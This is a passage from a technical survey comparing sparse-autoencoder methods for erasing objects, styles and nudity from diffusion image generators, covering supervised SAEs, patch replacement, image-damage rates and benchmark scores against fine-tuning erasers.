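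The concept assignment term $L_{\text{CA}}$ averages $-\log\sigma(v_c)$ over the concepts in the label, where $v_c$ is the assigned feature's score before TopK and $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. If the rabbit feature scores −2 on a rabbit patch, the penalty is 2.13, and if it scores 3, the penalty is 0.05. The decorrelation term $L_{\text{DC}}$ penalises object features that rise and fall together with style features. $L_1$ penalises large activations in general. The best weights were $\beta = 3$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. With $\beta = 10$, the generator produced completely white images.

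$L_{\text{CA}}$ applies only to concepts that are present. It raises the dog feature on dogs but doesn't lower it on cats, and the decorrelation term compares objects only with styles. This probably explains why the main version of SAEmnesia still gave cats and dogs the same top feature at 10 timesteps, as many as SAeUron. A version trained from scratch reduced this to three.

For most concepts, though, the training did concentrate information. The highest score for flowers rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404, and a nearest-neighbour classifier that used only an object's assigned feature did almost as well as one that used all 20,480 features. The scores are still small. A score of 0.04 means that the feature's share of the activation differs by only four percentage points, so the remaining features could still contain a good deal of information about flowers.

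### What SAEmnesia saves and what it gains

Cassano and colleagues count seven candidate multipliers and up to 30 features for SAeUron, or up to 210 combinations per object. With one feature per concept, only the seven multipliers remain to be tested, a reduction of 96.67%. This is a reduction in combinations rather than hours, and SAEmnesia moves some of the work into training. A training step takes 385 milliseconds instead of 71, and the researchers tried 27 sets of loss weights. But they do this work only once, whereas SAeUron's search must be repeated for every new object.

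The chosen multipliers also became smaller in magnitude, averaging −6.6 instead of −21.25. The edits aren't necessarily weaker, because the edit rule also multiplies by the feature's average activation, which the assignment term pushes up.

The ablations show which labels matter. Each supervised version in the table starts as an unsupervised SAE and is then trained further. The scores are percentages for erasing objects.

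| Training | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised (SAeUron) | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 |
| Object labels only | 95.75 | 85.92 | 75.09 |
| Object and style labels | 90.90 | 92.11 | 86.46 |
| Object and style labels, with decorrelation | 91.75 | 93.16 | 88.60 |
| Object and style labels, assignment term after TopK | 66.85 | 96.76 | 92.95 |

(The main results table gives 94.65, 91.39 and 88.48 for the version with decorrelation. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

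Labelling the styles improved retention more than the decorrelation term did, although the task was to erase objects. Without style labels, an object's feature may also encode part of the style, which is then removed when the feature is suppressed. Applying the assignment term after TopK made erasure much weaker, probably because features outside the top 32 then get no gradient from that term. Treating all features as competing classes, with object labels only, removed objects well but cut CRA to 57.71%.

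SAEmnesia's overall gain over SAeUron depends on which SAeUron result is the baseline. Cassano and colleagues report that SAEmnesia averages 91.51% over the three scores, about nine points more than the 82.29% they got when they ran SAeUron's released SAE. But Cywiński and Deja's published figures for SAeUron average 89.96%, and Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) got 89.41% when they reran it for *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*. SAEmnesia's gain over either of those results is about two points.

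The advantage was clearer when Cassano and colleagues erased nine objects together. SAEmnesia reached a UA of 92.4%, compared with 64% for SAeUron. Retain accuracy was poor for both, at 60.9% for SAEmnesia and 48.4% for SAeUron, so the side effects of erasing several objects accumulate even when each object has a dedicated feature.

Nudity was an exception to the rule of one feature per concept. The SAE was trained on only two nudity prompts, and suppressing one feature left 47 detected body parts on I2P, compared with 18 for SAeUron. Suppressing two features, still far fewer than the 205 SAeUron uses, reduced the count to nine, but with a multiplier of −600.

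### Guided SAEs from language models

The idea of tying features to labels also came to image generators from language models. In *SCAR*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) added a sparse autoencoder to an otherwise unchanged language model and conditioned the autoencoder on concepts such as toxicity. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) developed this into guided sparse autoencoders (G-SAEs), which tie features to labelled concepts during training. They tested G-SAEs on toxicity, writing style and private attributes, and report more effective steering with less loss of text quality.

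They also proposed a score for how completely one feature captures a concept. Part of it measures how much a classifier improves when it can use more than the best feature:

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{acc}_i - \text{acc}_0)$$

Here $\text{acc}_0$ is the accuracy with the best feature alone, and $\text{acc}_i$ is the accuracy as further features are added. If the best feature identifies rabbits 90% of the time and extra features raise this to 92% on average, the result is 0.98. For a concept that is badly split across features, the accuracies might be 55% and 95%, giving 0.6. Like other detection tests, this doesn't measure whether suppressing the feature erases the concept.

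In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues adapted G-SAEs to image generators, which they believe nobody had done before. Each concept $c$ has one decoder direction $d_c$, and on every patch where the concept's feature is above its average, the method subtracts a fixed amount of that direction:

$$x' = x - s\,d_c$$

(The paper subtracts a negative strength, which would add the concept, so the sign is presumably a mistake.) SAEmnesia changes strongly active patches more than weakly active ones, while this edit changes them all equally. This edit also works on the original activation, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the image.

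The researchers compared suppression with another kind of edit on four SAE methods, including the G-SAE, so the experiment was not designed to isolate the effect of the labels. As evidence for supervision, they cite a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, also on language models, in which dictionaries trained with labels beat unsupervised SAEs at both detecting and steering concepts.

### Separating whole patterns of features

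Kim and colleagues object that one feature may not be enough to represent a concept made of several parts. Their method, SAEParate, lets a concept use many features but trains the autoencoder to give different concepts different activation patterns. It uses contrastive learning, which makes activations more similar for examples with the same label and less similar for examples with different labels.

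SAEParate compares whole images rather than single patches. It takes each patch's feature activations before TopK and averages them, giving more weight to patches that pay more attention to the concept's word in the prompt. The rabbit's face therefore counts for more than the soil, which addresses the crude labelling in SAEmnesia. After scaling this average to length 1, the method has a vector $u_i$ for image $i$ at one timestep. The added loss for a pair $i, j$ with the same label is

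$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

with $\tau = 0.07$. Suppose a batch contains two dog vectors with a similarity of 0.9 and a cat vector whose similarity to the first dog is 0.8. The loss for this pair is 0.21. If training reduces the similarity to the cat to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.003. Unlike SAEmnesia's assignment term, this directly penalises overlap between cats and dogs. To make sure that every example has a partner with the same label, each batch includes activations from neighbouring timesteps.

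SAEParate also adds a hidden layer with a nonlinear function, GELU, to the encoder. The decoder stays linear, so suppressing a feature still changes one term of a sum. The next table gives the results for erasing objects, in per cent. Every SAE in it was trained on one eighth of the usual prompts.

| Training | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised SAE | 58.14 | 96.74 | 97.45 |
| Nonlinear encoder only | 47.55 | 96.69 | 97.53 |
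| Contrastive loss only | 83.82 | 95.23 | 91.55 |
| Both, with all patches weighted equally | 79.41 | 97.28 | 95.56 |
| Both, with attention weights (SAEParate) | 95.59 | 96.48 | 93.46 |
| Matryoshka SAE, without labels | 81.18 | 95.61 | 91.06 |

The extra layer helps only when combined with the contrastive loss, and the attention weights account for 16 points of UA. The Matryoshka SAE in the last row trains nested groups of features, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own. It uses no labels, yet it did nearly as well as the contrastive loss with the ordinary encoder. A better unsupervised SAE may therefore provide some of the benefit credited to supervision. Combining SAEParate with the Matryoshka objective did not improve the average score further.

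With the full training set, SAEParate averaged 95.12% on objects, against 89.41% for SAeUron. Training SAeUron for as many passes through the data as SAEParate didn't improve its results, so the gap isn't due to longer training. SAEParate needed one to four features per object, 2.4 on average, so it still requires a search over the number of features, but a much smaller one than SAeUron's. The object classes that Kim and colleagues compared also no longer shared any selected features.

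The separation made reconstruction somewhat less accurate, with unexplained variance rising from 0.172 to 0.217 in a matched comparison. Kim and colleagues add the reconstruction error back after the edit, so this loss of accuracy matters less. They say SAeUron does this too, which supports Cywiński and Deja's description of their own method.

Kim and colleagues tested their objection to SAEmnesia by erasing combinations such as dogs in the Cartoon style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other things in the Cartoon style. SAEParate averaged 94.52% over four removal and retention scores, compared with 56.93% for SAeUron and 51.59% for an adapted SAEmnesia. The adapted SAEmnesia, which gave each combination its own feature, therefore did no better than SAeUron, which is trained without supervision. However, the comparison favours SAEParate, because its training gave four times the usual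 weight to near misses and drew at least a fifth of each batch from the combinations to be erased, while the adapted SAEmnesia omitted its decorrelation term.

The advantage of both supervised methods was less clear on other generators. On SDXL Turbo, Cassano and colleagues raised UA from 13.92% to 63.63%, but IRA fell from 85.55% to 45.15%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, a transformer, SAEParate raised UA from 43.3% to 71.7%, but retain accuracy fell from 70.8% to 60.3%. The classifiers were trained on UnlearnCanvas images, so the absolute figures are unreliable, but in both cases better removal came with worse retention.

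### Protecting neighbouring concepts during the edit

A method can also reduce interference without changing how the SAE learns. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains an ordinary TopK SAE with 3,072 features on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It uses labels only after training, when it picks target features using prompts with and without the unwanted concept, much as SNCE does.

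The method then removes the targets' contribution from the hidden state and runs the result through the encoder again. Harmless features whose activations change most are "coupled" to the target, and the edit has to protect them. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the coupled features' decoder directions, the edit is

$$d^* = (I - QQ^T)\sum_{i\in\text{targets}} z_i d_i, \qquad h' = h - \lambda\,d^*$$

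Suppose, in two dimensions, that the coupled feature "skin" points along the first axis and the nudity features contribute the vector (3, 4). The method subtracts only (0, 4), which leaves the hidden state's position along the skin axis unchanged but also leaves part of the nudity signal, (3, 0). If most of a concept lies in the protected directions, the edit removes little of it.

On I2P, OrthoEraser reduced the number of detected body parts to five, compared with 17 for SNCE. Its FID on COCO captions was 1.15, while SNCE's was 16.64. The projection may not be the main reason for either result. OrthoEraser edits layer 10 and SNCE edits layer 9, and when Shi and colleagues moved their edit to layer 9, they also got 17 detections. The FID may differ because SNCE subtracts the same amount from every prompt, whereas OrthoEraser's edit depends on the activations $z_i$ from the user's prompt.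 If a caption about a bus activates no nudity features, it would stay unchanged even without the projection.

### The price of labels

A feature trained with labels is weaker evidence about the generator than one learned without them. SAeUron's feature for animal heads is some evidence about how the generator represents animals, because it emerged without supervision. When SAEmnesia's dog feature responds to dogs, it shows that training worked and that some direction distinguishes dogs from other concepts. SAEParate's nonlinear encoder supports an even weaker conclusion, since its extra layer can combine several things that the generator represents separately.

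*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) goes furthest in this direction. Its method has no encoder. The researchers decide in advance which features stand for which concepts, and training only finds the vectors for those features. On prompt embeddings from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the method could handle new combinations of known concepts. This is useful for control, but the dictionary contains only concepts that the researchers chose.

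The list of concepts also has to exist before training, though SAEParate can use a very coarse one. To remove golden retrievers, Kim and colleagues labelled images only as "forget" or "retain", with 13 other breeds grouped under "retain". Every golden retriever disappeared, and retain accuracy for the other breeds was 77.2%, compared with 33.1% for SAeUron. The labels still have to identify the target before training, so removing poodles next would require new labels and possibly a new SAE.

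For a concept outside the list, Cassano and colleagues suggest either retraining or choosing the existing feature with the highest score, much as SAeUron does. SAEmnesia and SAEParate both repeated SAeUron's test on 25 styles missing from the SAE's training data.

| Method | UA on unseen styles | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 51.00% | 67.38% | 98.36% |
| SAEmnesia | 53.07% | 69.93% | 98.26% |
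| SAEParate | 72.60% | 68.49% | 98.40% |

SAEmnesia's labels made little difference to unlabeled styles. SAEParate removed many more of these styles, perhaps because learning to separate 25 styles also helps to separate new ones, but it damaged the remaining styles about as much as the other methods did. Kim and colleagues also report a large gain in CRA over all 50 styles, from 80.74% to 97.40%, but the lower figure is SAeUron's inconsistent total.

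A longer list would reduce the number of unseen concepts, but the number of features limits how many concepts can each have their own. SAEmnesia assigns 70 of its 20,480 features. Cassano and colleagues expect difficulties at around 20,000 concepts, which would take up nearly the whole SAE. A larger SAE would provide more room, but they expect keeping similar concepts apart to be the harder problem.

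## Image damage from strong suppression and how patch replacement reduces it

Removing an object through SAE features usually takes a strong negative multiplier, since setting the features to zero leaves most objects recognisable. In *Look But Don't Touch* (June 2026), Cassano and colleagues found that this strong suppression visibly corrupted about half of the images, damage that UA, IRA and CRA don't measure. They then used the same SAEs only to locate the object and overwrote the patches there with other patches from the same image, which greatly reduced the damage.

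### Activations outside the normal range

In the earlier dog example, a multiplier of −20 in Cywiński and Deja's edit rule moved a patch's vector thirteen times as far as removing the muzzle feature would have. The denoiser's later layers then receive a vector unlike those they received in training. Training adjusted these layers to make good predictions from the activations that normally reach them, but did not control their output for other activations.

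Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, describe how an edit travels through the rest of the network. If an edit changes a block's output $h$ by a small amount $\Delta h$, the predicted noise changes by about

$$\Delta\epsilon \approx J\,\Delta h$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how sensitive the prediction is to each number in $h$. For small edits, doubling the edit doubles the effect. But $J$ describes the network only in the neighbourhood of $h$, so the formula can't predict what a very large edit will do. The effects also accumulate, because each edited prediction changes the latent that the next timestep starts from.

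Cassano and colleagues recorded activations after suppression with four kinds of SAE and compared them with the originals. The table gives their results for each method's median multiplier.

| Method | Multipliers tried | Values outside the original range | Vector lengths outside the original range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | −1 to −30 | 27.6% | 51.3% |
| SAEmnesia | −1 to −30 | 28.0% | 44.7% |
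| G-SAE | −1 to −5 | 18.8% | 99.5% |
| SAE on SDXL Turbo | −1 to −40 | 83.7% | 100% |

(The paper's text also says that half of the SDXL Turbo activations lie outside the range, which doesn't match its own 83.7%.)

The original vectors mostly had lengths of around 100, while some of the edited ones reached about 1,000. The results in the G-SAE row are consistent with each other because a vector can have an unusual length without any unusual values. For example, a vector with 1,280 values of about 2.8 each has a length of 100. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length changes a typical value by about 2.8, which may well leave it within the normal range. But the length rises to 141, which is far outside the original range if nearly all the original lengths are close to 100.

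### How often the images are damaged

To measure visible damage, the researchers had Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, label each image "GOOD" or "BAD". An image was bad if it had a large grey, white or black blob that didn't match the surrounding style, if it was mostly one flat colour, or if it showed a faint ghostly shape against a flat background. The instructions allowed abstract, noisy or heavily stylised images. The artifact rate is the share of images labelled bad. This rate doesn't count other mistakes, such as a convincing cat where the prompt asked for a horse.

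Without erasure, the artifact rate was 2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% for SDXL Turbo, each measured on 1,020 images. With suppression, it rose to 57% for SAeUron, 49.8% for SAEmnesia, 43.1% for the G-SAE and 61% for the SDXL Turbo SAE.

The artifact rates only loosely follow the activation measurements. The G-SAE had the fewest artifacts, although nearly all its vectors had unusual lengths. The SDXL Turbo SAE pushed three times as many values out of range as SAeUron, yet its artifact rate was only four points higher. Unusual activations are a plausible cause of the damage, but neither measurement is enough to predict its extent.

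Eighteen people also judged a subset of 150 images. The table compares their majority votes with the model's answers.

| Images judged to have artifacts | People | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| SAEmnesia with suppression | 90.7% | 39.5% |
| SAEmnesia with patch replacement | 10.0% | 14.0% |

The human raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). They ranked the three sets in the same order as the model but found damage in more than twice as many of the suppressed images, so the automatic damage rates for suppression are probably too low.

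The damage was worst for nudity, where 98% of images had artifacts after SAEmnesia suppressed its nudity feature. The count of 47 detected body parts on I2P may partly reflect this damage, because a detector won't find many body parts in images that are largely grey blobs. FID and CLIPScore on COCO captions changed little because ordinary captions seldom activate a nudity feature, so the edit has little effect on those images. FID was 14.72, compared with 14.04 for the unedited model, and CLIPScore was 30.98, compared with 31.34.

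### Replacing patches instead of pushing features

Patch replacement, which Cassano and colleagues call PER, also runs during generation and leaves the weights unchanged. At each timestep it works as follows:

1. The SAE encodes every patch, and the method marks those where the concept's features indicate that it is present.
2. The method widens the marked area by one patch, because information about the object spreads into neighbouring patches.
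3. It overwrites each marked patch's activation vector with the vector of an unmarked patch, chosen at random from the same feature map.
4. The next block of the denoiser receives the altered feature map.

Suppose a dog covers a 4 × 4 block of patches in a 16 × 16 feature map. The method widens this block by one patch in every direction to 6 × 6, so it overwrites 36 of the 256 patches, perhaps with patches of lawn and sky.

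Each replacement is a vector that the denoiser has just produced for the same image at the same timestep. Some end up in odd places, such as a patch of sky in the middle of a lawn, but the researchers found that the replacement vectors had nearly the same distribution of values as the full set of patches. The method also needs no multiplier, whereas the researchers had to try six to nine multipliers per concept for the other methods.

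Mask width strongly affects how well the method works. The table lists unlearning accuracy, then in-domain retain accuracy, in per cent.

| Widening | SAeUron | SAEmnesia | G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.12 / 95.57 | 77.84 / 95.73 | 93.33 / 95.39 |
| One patch | 85.37 / 81.14 | 91.37 / 91.92 | 94.02 / 96.11 |
| Two patches | 88.82 / 84.57 | 93.92 / 85.16 | 91.72 / 84.61 |

With SAeUron's features, the unwidened mask fails about half the time. In the first timesteps, the feature map is still noisy and the marked patches are few and scattered, so without widening, most of the replacement happens later. This may be one reason for the failures, because Tinaz and colleagues found that an object's position is largely settled by then. The G-SAE hardly needs a wider mask, which suggests that its features already cover most of the object.

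Cassano and colleagues also tried copying the nearest unmarked patch instead of a random one. This seems the more natural choice, but in one comparison with SAEmnesia it lowered UA from 77.84% to 59.51%. A patch right beside a dog may still contain some information about the dog. (The paper says random replacement won on every measure, but its table shows slightly better retention with the nearest patch. The table also labels the mask as widened by one patch, although the random-replacement scores are identical to those for the unwidened mask elsewhere.)

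Filling the marked patches with random noise averaged 89.86% over UA, IRA and CRA, almost as high as the 90.95% for randomly chosen real patches. So these scores depend little on whether the replacements look like normal activations. The main reason to use real patches is image quality, but this comparison doesn't include artifact rates.

### Where replacement helped and where it didn't

The next table compares suppression with replacement for erasing objects, using the same SAE for both and widening the mask by one patch. All figures are percentages.

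| SAE | Edit | UA | IRA | CRA | Artifact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Suppression | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron | Replacement | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | Suppression | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia | Replacement | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | Suppression | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 | 43.1 |
| G-SAE | Replacement | 94.02 | 96.11 | 95.87 | 22.5 |
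| SDXL Turbo SAE | Suppression | 13.92 | 85.55 | – | 61.0 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | Replacement | 14.41 | 86.06 | – | 8.0 |

The usual average of UA, IRA and CRA hardly reflects the improvement in image quality, rising only from 82.29% to 84.35% for SAeUron. When Cassano and colleagues add the share of images without artifacts as a fourth score, the average rises from 72.47% to 84.19%. FID for images of objects that the method was supposed to keep also improved, falling from 50.56 to 34.88 for SAeUron and from 40.82 to 33.35 for SAEmnesia.

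In a separate study, 26 people compared 47 pairs of images, one made with SAEmnesia's suppression and the other with replacement. Of their 1,183 judgements, 885 favoured replacement, 42 favoured suppression and 256 were ties. Excluding ties, people preferred replacement in 95.5% of judgements. However, 231 of the ties were "both bad", so people found neither image acceptable in almost a fifth of all judgements.

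The improvement varied widely between objects. With SAeUron's features, the artifact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears. For dogs it fell only from 56.9% to 52.9%, and for humans it stayed at 31.4%. If the 1,020 images were split evenly among the 20 objects, each object had 51 images, and the change for dogs was two images.

Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. If its features had only missed the dogs, the method would have left those patches unchanged and the dogs intact. Damage to half the images suggests that the features marked too many patches, or different patches from one timestep to the next.

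On SDXL Turbo, neither edit erased the objects, so the fall from 61% to 8% isn't a success. With suppression, the classifier still recognised the object that the method was meant to erase in 86.08% of images, slightly more often than it recognised the objects that the method was meant to keep (85.55%). The unlearning accuracy (UA) of about 14% is therefore roughly the classifier's ordinary error rate on this model. The SAE was trained on activations from up.0.1, the style block, so other blocks can still draw a dog after the edit, even if the SAE's features locate the dog exactly.

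For nudity, patch replacement reduced the artifact rate with SAEmnesia from 98% to 39.7%. The number of detected body parts fell from 47 to 27 with SAEmnesia but rose from 18 to 21 with SAeUron's features. Replacement didn't make the erasers consistently harder to attack.

Patch replacement copies from patches that don't contain the concept, so it is a poor fit for styles. A picture in the Van Gogh style may have no such patches. Replacement also removes everything else in a patch, so erasing a dog may also erase the ball in its mouth.

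### Are features poor controls, or only when pushed hard?

Cassano and colleagues conclude that SAE features are good detectors but are "not inherently suitable as control knobs". The strongest support for this is that suppressing the features damaged about half the images, while using the same features for patch replacement damaged far fewer and usually removed the object about as well. Plain ablation isn't a good alternative to suppression either, since it rarely removes an object.

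But Cassano and colleagues' version of SAeUron may have been more damaging than the original. Its CRA was 74.14%, while Kim and colleagues list the published figure as 95.58%. That is higher than even the 86.55% that Cassano and colleagues reached with replacement. Their equations also leave out the SAE's reconstruction error, which may cause some of the damage. Passing activations through the SAE without changing any feature would show how much damage this omission causes.

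The tuned multipliers for objects go as low as −30, but in Cywiński and Deja's sweep, −5 was enough to remove the object from most images when they suppressed 30 features. In the dog example, a multiplier of −5 on one feature moves the patch by 3.2, compared with 10.4 at −20. The artifact rates are for the tuned multipliers, so we can't tell from them whether using a weaker multiplier on more features would produce fewer artifacts.

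The study also tested objects and nudity, but not styles. Kim and colleagues removed styles with one feature and a multiplier of only −0.1, reaching a UA of 99.6%. With the numbers from the dog example, this would change an activation of 0.8 to −0.048, almost the same as setting it to zero. An edit this small is unlikely to push activations far out of range. Kim and colleagues call the artifact problem "orthogonal" to their work, which concerns how well the SAE separates concepts. They still use negative multipliers for objects, so better separation doesn't remove the need for them.

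Another option is to limit the size of the edit. Lei and Yao trained one SAE for four blocks and all 50 timesteps of SDXL, and they subtract features from each block's output:

$$h' = h - \lambda\,\sigma_b \sum_j z_j\, g_j\, w_j\, d_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $d_j$ is its decoder direction. The weight $g_j$ falls from 1 for the highest-ranked feature to 0.1 for the tenth, $w_j$ varies with the timestep around an average of 1, and $\sigma_b$ converts the result back to the block's original scale. With $\lambda = 10$, the setting for objects, the highest-ranked feature would be at about −9 times its original strength without a limit on the edit. The method caps the relative size of the change at 0.2 per timestep so that the edit can't overwhelm the rest of the activation.

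After edits with $\lambda = 5$ to remove nudity, NudeNet detected exposed body parts in only one of the 139 I2P images where it had found them before, because of a visible foot. The smaller edits may be sufficient because they are made in four blocks at once. But the evidence on image quality consists mainly of sample pictures, and these show other problems. Erasing a horse could turn it into a person with a similar outline, and erasing a green truck left green in the background. Styles such as cyberpunk weakened but didn't fully disappear, even with 50 features per block, so styles may have been easy to remove elsewhere partly because those in UnlearnCanvas are uniform and artificial.

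Xu and colleagues give further evidence that moderate edits can work. They set the edit strength to a fraction of the typical activation vector length at each timestep. On average, editing with a single feature moved the chosen region towards the requested attribute with every SAE and generator they tested. However, these edits add an attribute, such as a wooden surface on a table, which is easier than deleting the table.

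Even so, Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the gap between detection and control. They selected features more precisely by subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress", so that features for dresses in general no longer ranked highly. This raised the average improvement in the target region by 40% on SANA-Sprint and 11% on Nitro-1-PixArt, but didn't consistently reduce changes to the rest of the picture. They attribute this to the selection depending on what activates a feature, while the side effects depend on what its decoder direction adds to the model.

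### The same gap in language models

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and control separately for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 language models. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a text with the concept higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For control, a language model rated how well the output included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and these ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 2.

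| Method | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe, a direction trained only to detect | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing SAE features with labelled examples made them much better at detecting concepts but slightly worse at controlling the model's output, which closely resembles what Cassano and colleagues found in images. The gap between detection and control is even wider for the linear probe, so the problem isn't specific to SAEs. A direction that recognises a concept well may not produce it well, though results for ReFT-r1 suggest that training for control can help. As in images, stronger edits did more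 damage, here by making the model worse at following instructions.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They matched features to topics using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, tuned the strength for each feature and kept the SAE's reconstruction error. On several of the forums, the features steered the model about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but usually less well than prompting. The results changed little when they skipped the one selection step that tested a feature's effect on the output, so features chosen for detecting a topic could also steer the model here.

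One possible reason is that AxBench used a single strength for all features, as Jørgensen and Hansen say, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for every concept. A clearer difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and topics, whereas Wu and colleagues had to steer towards every concept on AxBench's list. Erasure is closer to AxBench in this respect, because someone who needs to remove dogs can't choose another concept with a better feature.

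## Removal and retention compared with fine-tuning erasers

Researchers have scored both fine-tuning erasers and SAE methods on UnlearnCanvas, using the same copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the same classifiers. When erasing a style, the SAE methods preserve other styles and objects much better than the fine-tuning erasers do. When erasing objects, the fine-tuning eraser SalUn does about as well as the best SAE methods. SAeUron's average for object erasure varies by almost eight points depending on the paper.

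### Styles and objects on UnlearnCanvas

All figures in the table are percentages. Cassano and colleagues tested the G-SAE and patch replacement only on objects, so those rows have no style scores.

| Method | Style UA | Style IRA | Style CRA | Object UA | Object IRA | Object CRA | Object average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.58 | 80.97 | 93.96 | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 | 64.05 |
| UCE | 98.40 | 60.22 | 47.71 | 94.31 | 39.35 | 34.67 | 56.11 |
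| CA | 60.82 | 96.01 | 92.70 | 46.67 | 90.11 | 81.97 | 72.92 |
| SalUn | 86.26 | 90.39 | 95.08 | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 94.28 |
| EDiff | 92.42 | 73.91 | 98.93 | 86.67 | 94.03 | 48.48 | 76.39 |
| SAeUron (version 3) | 95.80 | 99.10 | 99.40 | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 89.96 |
| SAEmnesia | 96.60 | 98.67 | 99.30 | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 91.51 |
| SAEParate | 99.60 | 99.24 | 98.30 | 95.20 | 95.91 | 94.26 | 95.12 |
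| G-SAE | – | – | – | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 | 89.94 |
| SAeUron, patch replacement | – | – | – | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 | 84.35 |
| SAEmnesia, patch replacement | – | – | – | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 | 93.75 |
| G-SAE, patch replacement | – | – | – | 94.02 | 96.11 | 95.87 | 95.33 |

(Cassano and colleagues print 93.45 for SAEmnesia with patch replacement, but their three scores average 93.75.)

SAeUron's lead on styles comes from retention. ESD and UCE remove the target style slightly more often, leaving it recognisable in fewer than 2% of images, compared with 4.2% for SAeUron. But the classifier mislabels about a fifth of the images in other styles after ESD removes one style, two fifths after UCE, and fewer than 1% after SAeUron, which is about the same as for the unedited model. Averaged over the three scores, SAeUron reaches 98.10% and ESD, the best fine-tuning method here, reaches 91.17%.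 SAEParate removes styles more often than ESD and retains the others about as well as SAeUron.

Objects are harder for nearly every method. ESD and UCE remove the target object more than 92% of the time, but the edited model then draws many other objects and styles unrecognisably. CA keeps most of the other objects but fails to remove the target more than half the time. SalUn is the exception and scores well on all three measures. Its training may suit this test especially well, because it replaces the erased object with another that the classifier can label. Cywiński and Deja point out that SAeUron puts nothing in place of the object it removes, so the classifier has to guess. If it guessed evenly among its 20 labels, it would pick the removed object about 5% of the time. That would lower UA by about five points, so guessing could explain only part of SAeUron's 21% failure rate.

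Two SAE methods, the G-SAE with patch replacement and SAEParate, score about one point above SalUn's 94.28% on objects. The standard deviation of the G-SAE's average is 1.1, so its result is better described as a tie with SalUn. The comparison also omits visible damage, which affected 22.5% of the G-SAE images even with patch replacement. Cassano and colleagues did not measure this rate for SalUn.

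If styles and objects count equally, SalUn averages 92.43%, SAeUron 94.03%, SAEmnesia 94.85% and SAEParate 97.09%. All three SAE methods average higher than SalUn, mostly because of their results on styles.

The published FID scores don't help much in ranking the methods. They do show that UCE damages the model badly, with a score of 182.01 compared with 61.05 for SalUn and 62.15 for SAeUron. In the SAEmnesia paper, Cassano and colleagues list 62.69 for SAeUron, the average of its scores of 124.11 for objects and 1.26 for styles. An FID near 1 means that two sets of images are almost indistinguishable, while 124 means that they differ greatly, so the two scores were probably computed against different kinds of reference images. Their average doesn't measure anything in particular, even though it is close to the other methods' scores.

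### Three scores for the same baseline

Most later SAE erasers report their progress relative to SAeUron, so its score on objects affects how large that progress looks.

| SAeUron on objects | UA | IRA | CRA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and Deja, version 1 | 84.23 | 90.05 | 76.78 | 83.69 |
| Cywiński and Deja, version 3 | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 89.96 |
| Cassano and colleagues' rerun | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 |

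The rise from version 1 to version 3 comes entirely from retention, with CRA alone improving by almost 19 points. Yet the settings that Cywiński and Deja list became stronger. In version 1 they suppressed an average of 1.9 features per object, with multipliers averaging about −12. In version 3 they suppressed about 15 features, with multipliers averaging about −21. For waterfalls, the multiplier went from −1 to −30. Stronger edits should have damaged more of the other images, so something besides the settings must have changed. The reported slowdown during generation also fell sharply, which would fit a change in the code.

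Cassano and colleagues got the lower figure in the 2026 papers by running the released checkpoints and code. The multipliers they list for SAeUron match version 3 for all 20 objects, but their retention scores are close to version 1's. Unsuitable settings are again probably not the cause, since retain accuracy never fell below 91% in Cywiński and Deja's sweep.

The difference may come from the SAE's reconstruction error, which Cassano and colleagues' equations for SAeUron leave out, though the evidence is only circumstantial. Without that error, images would probably lose some texture, which would affect the style classifier most, and CRA is the score that differs most between the rerun and version 3. Kim and colleagues, who developed SAEParate, describe SAeUron as adding the error back, and their rerun came close to version 3.

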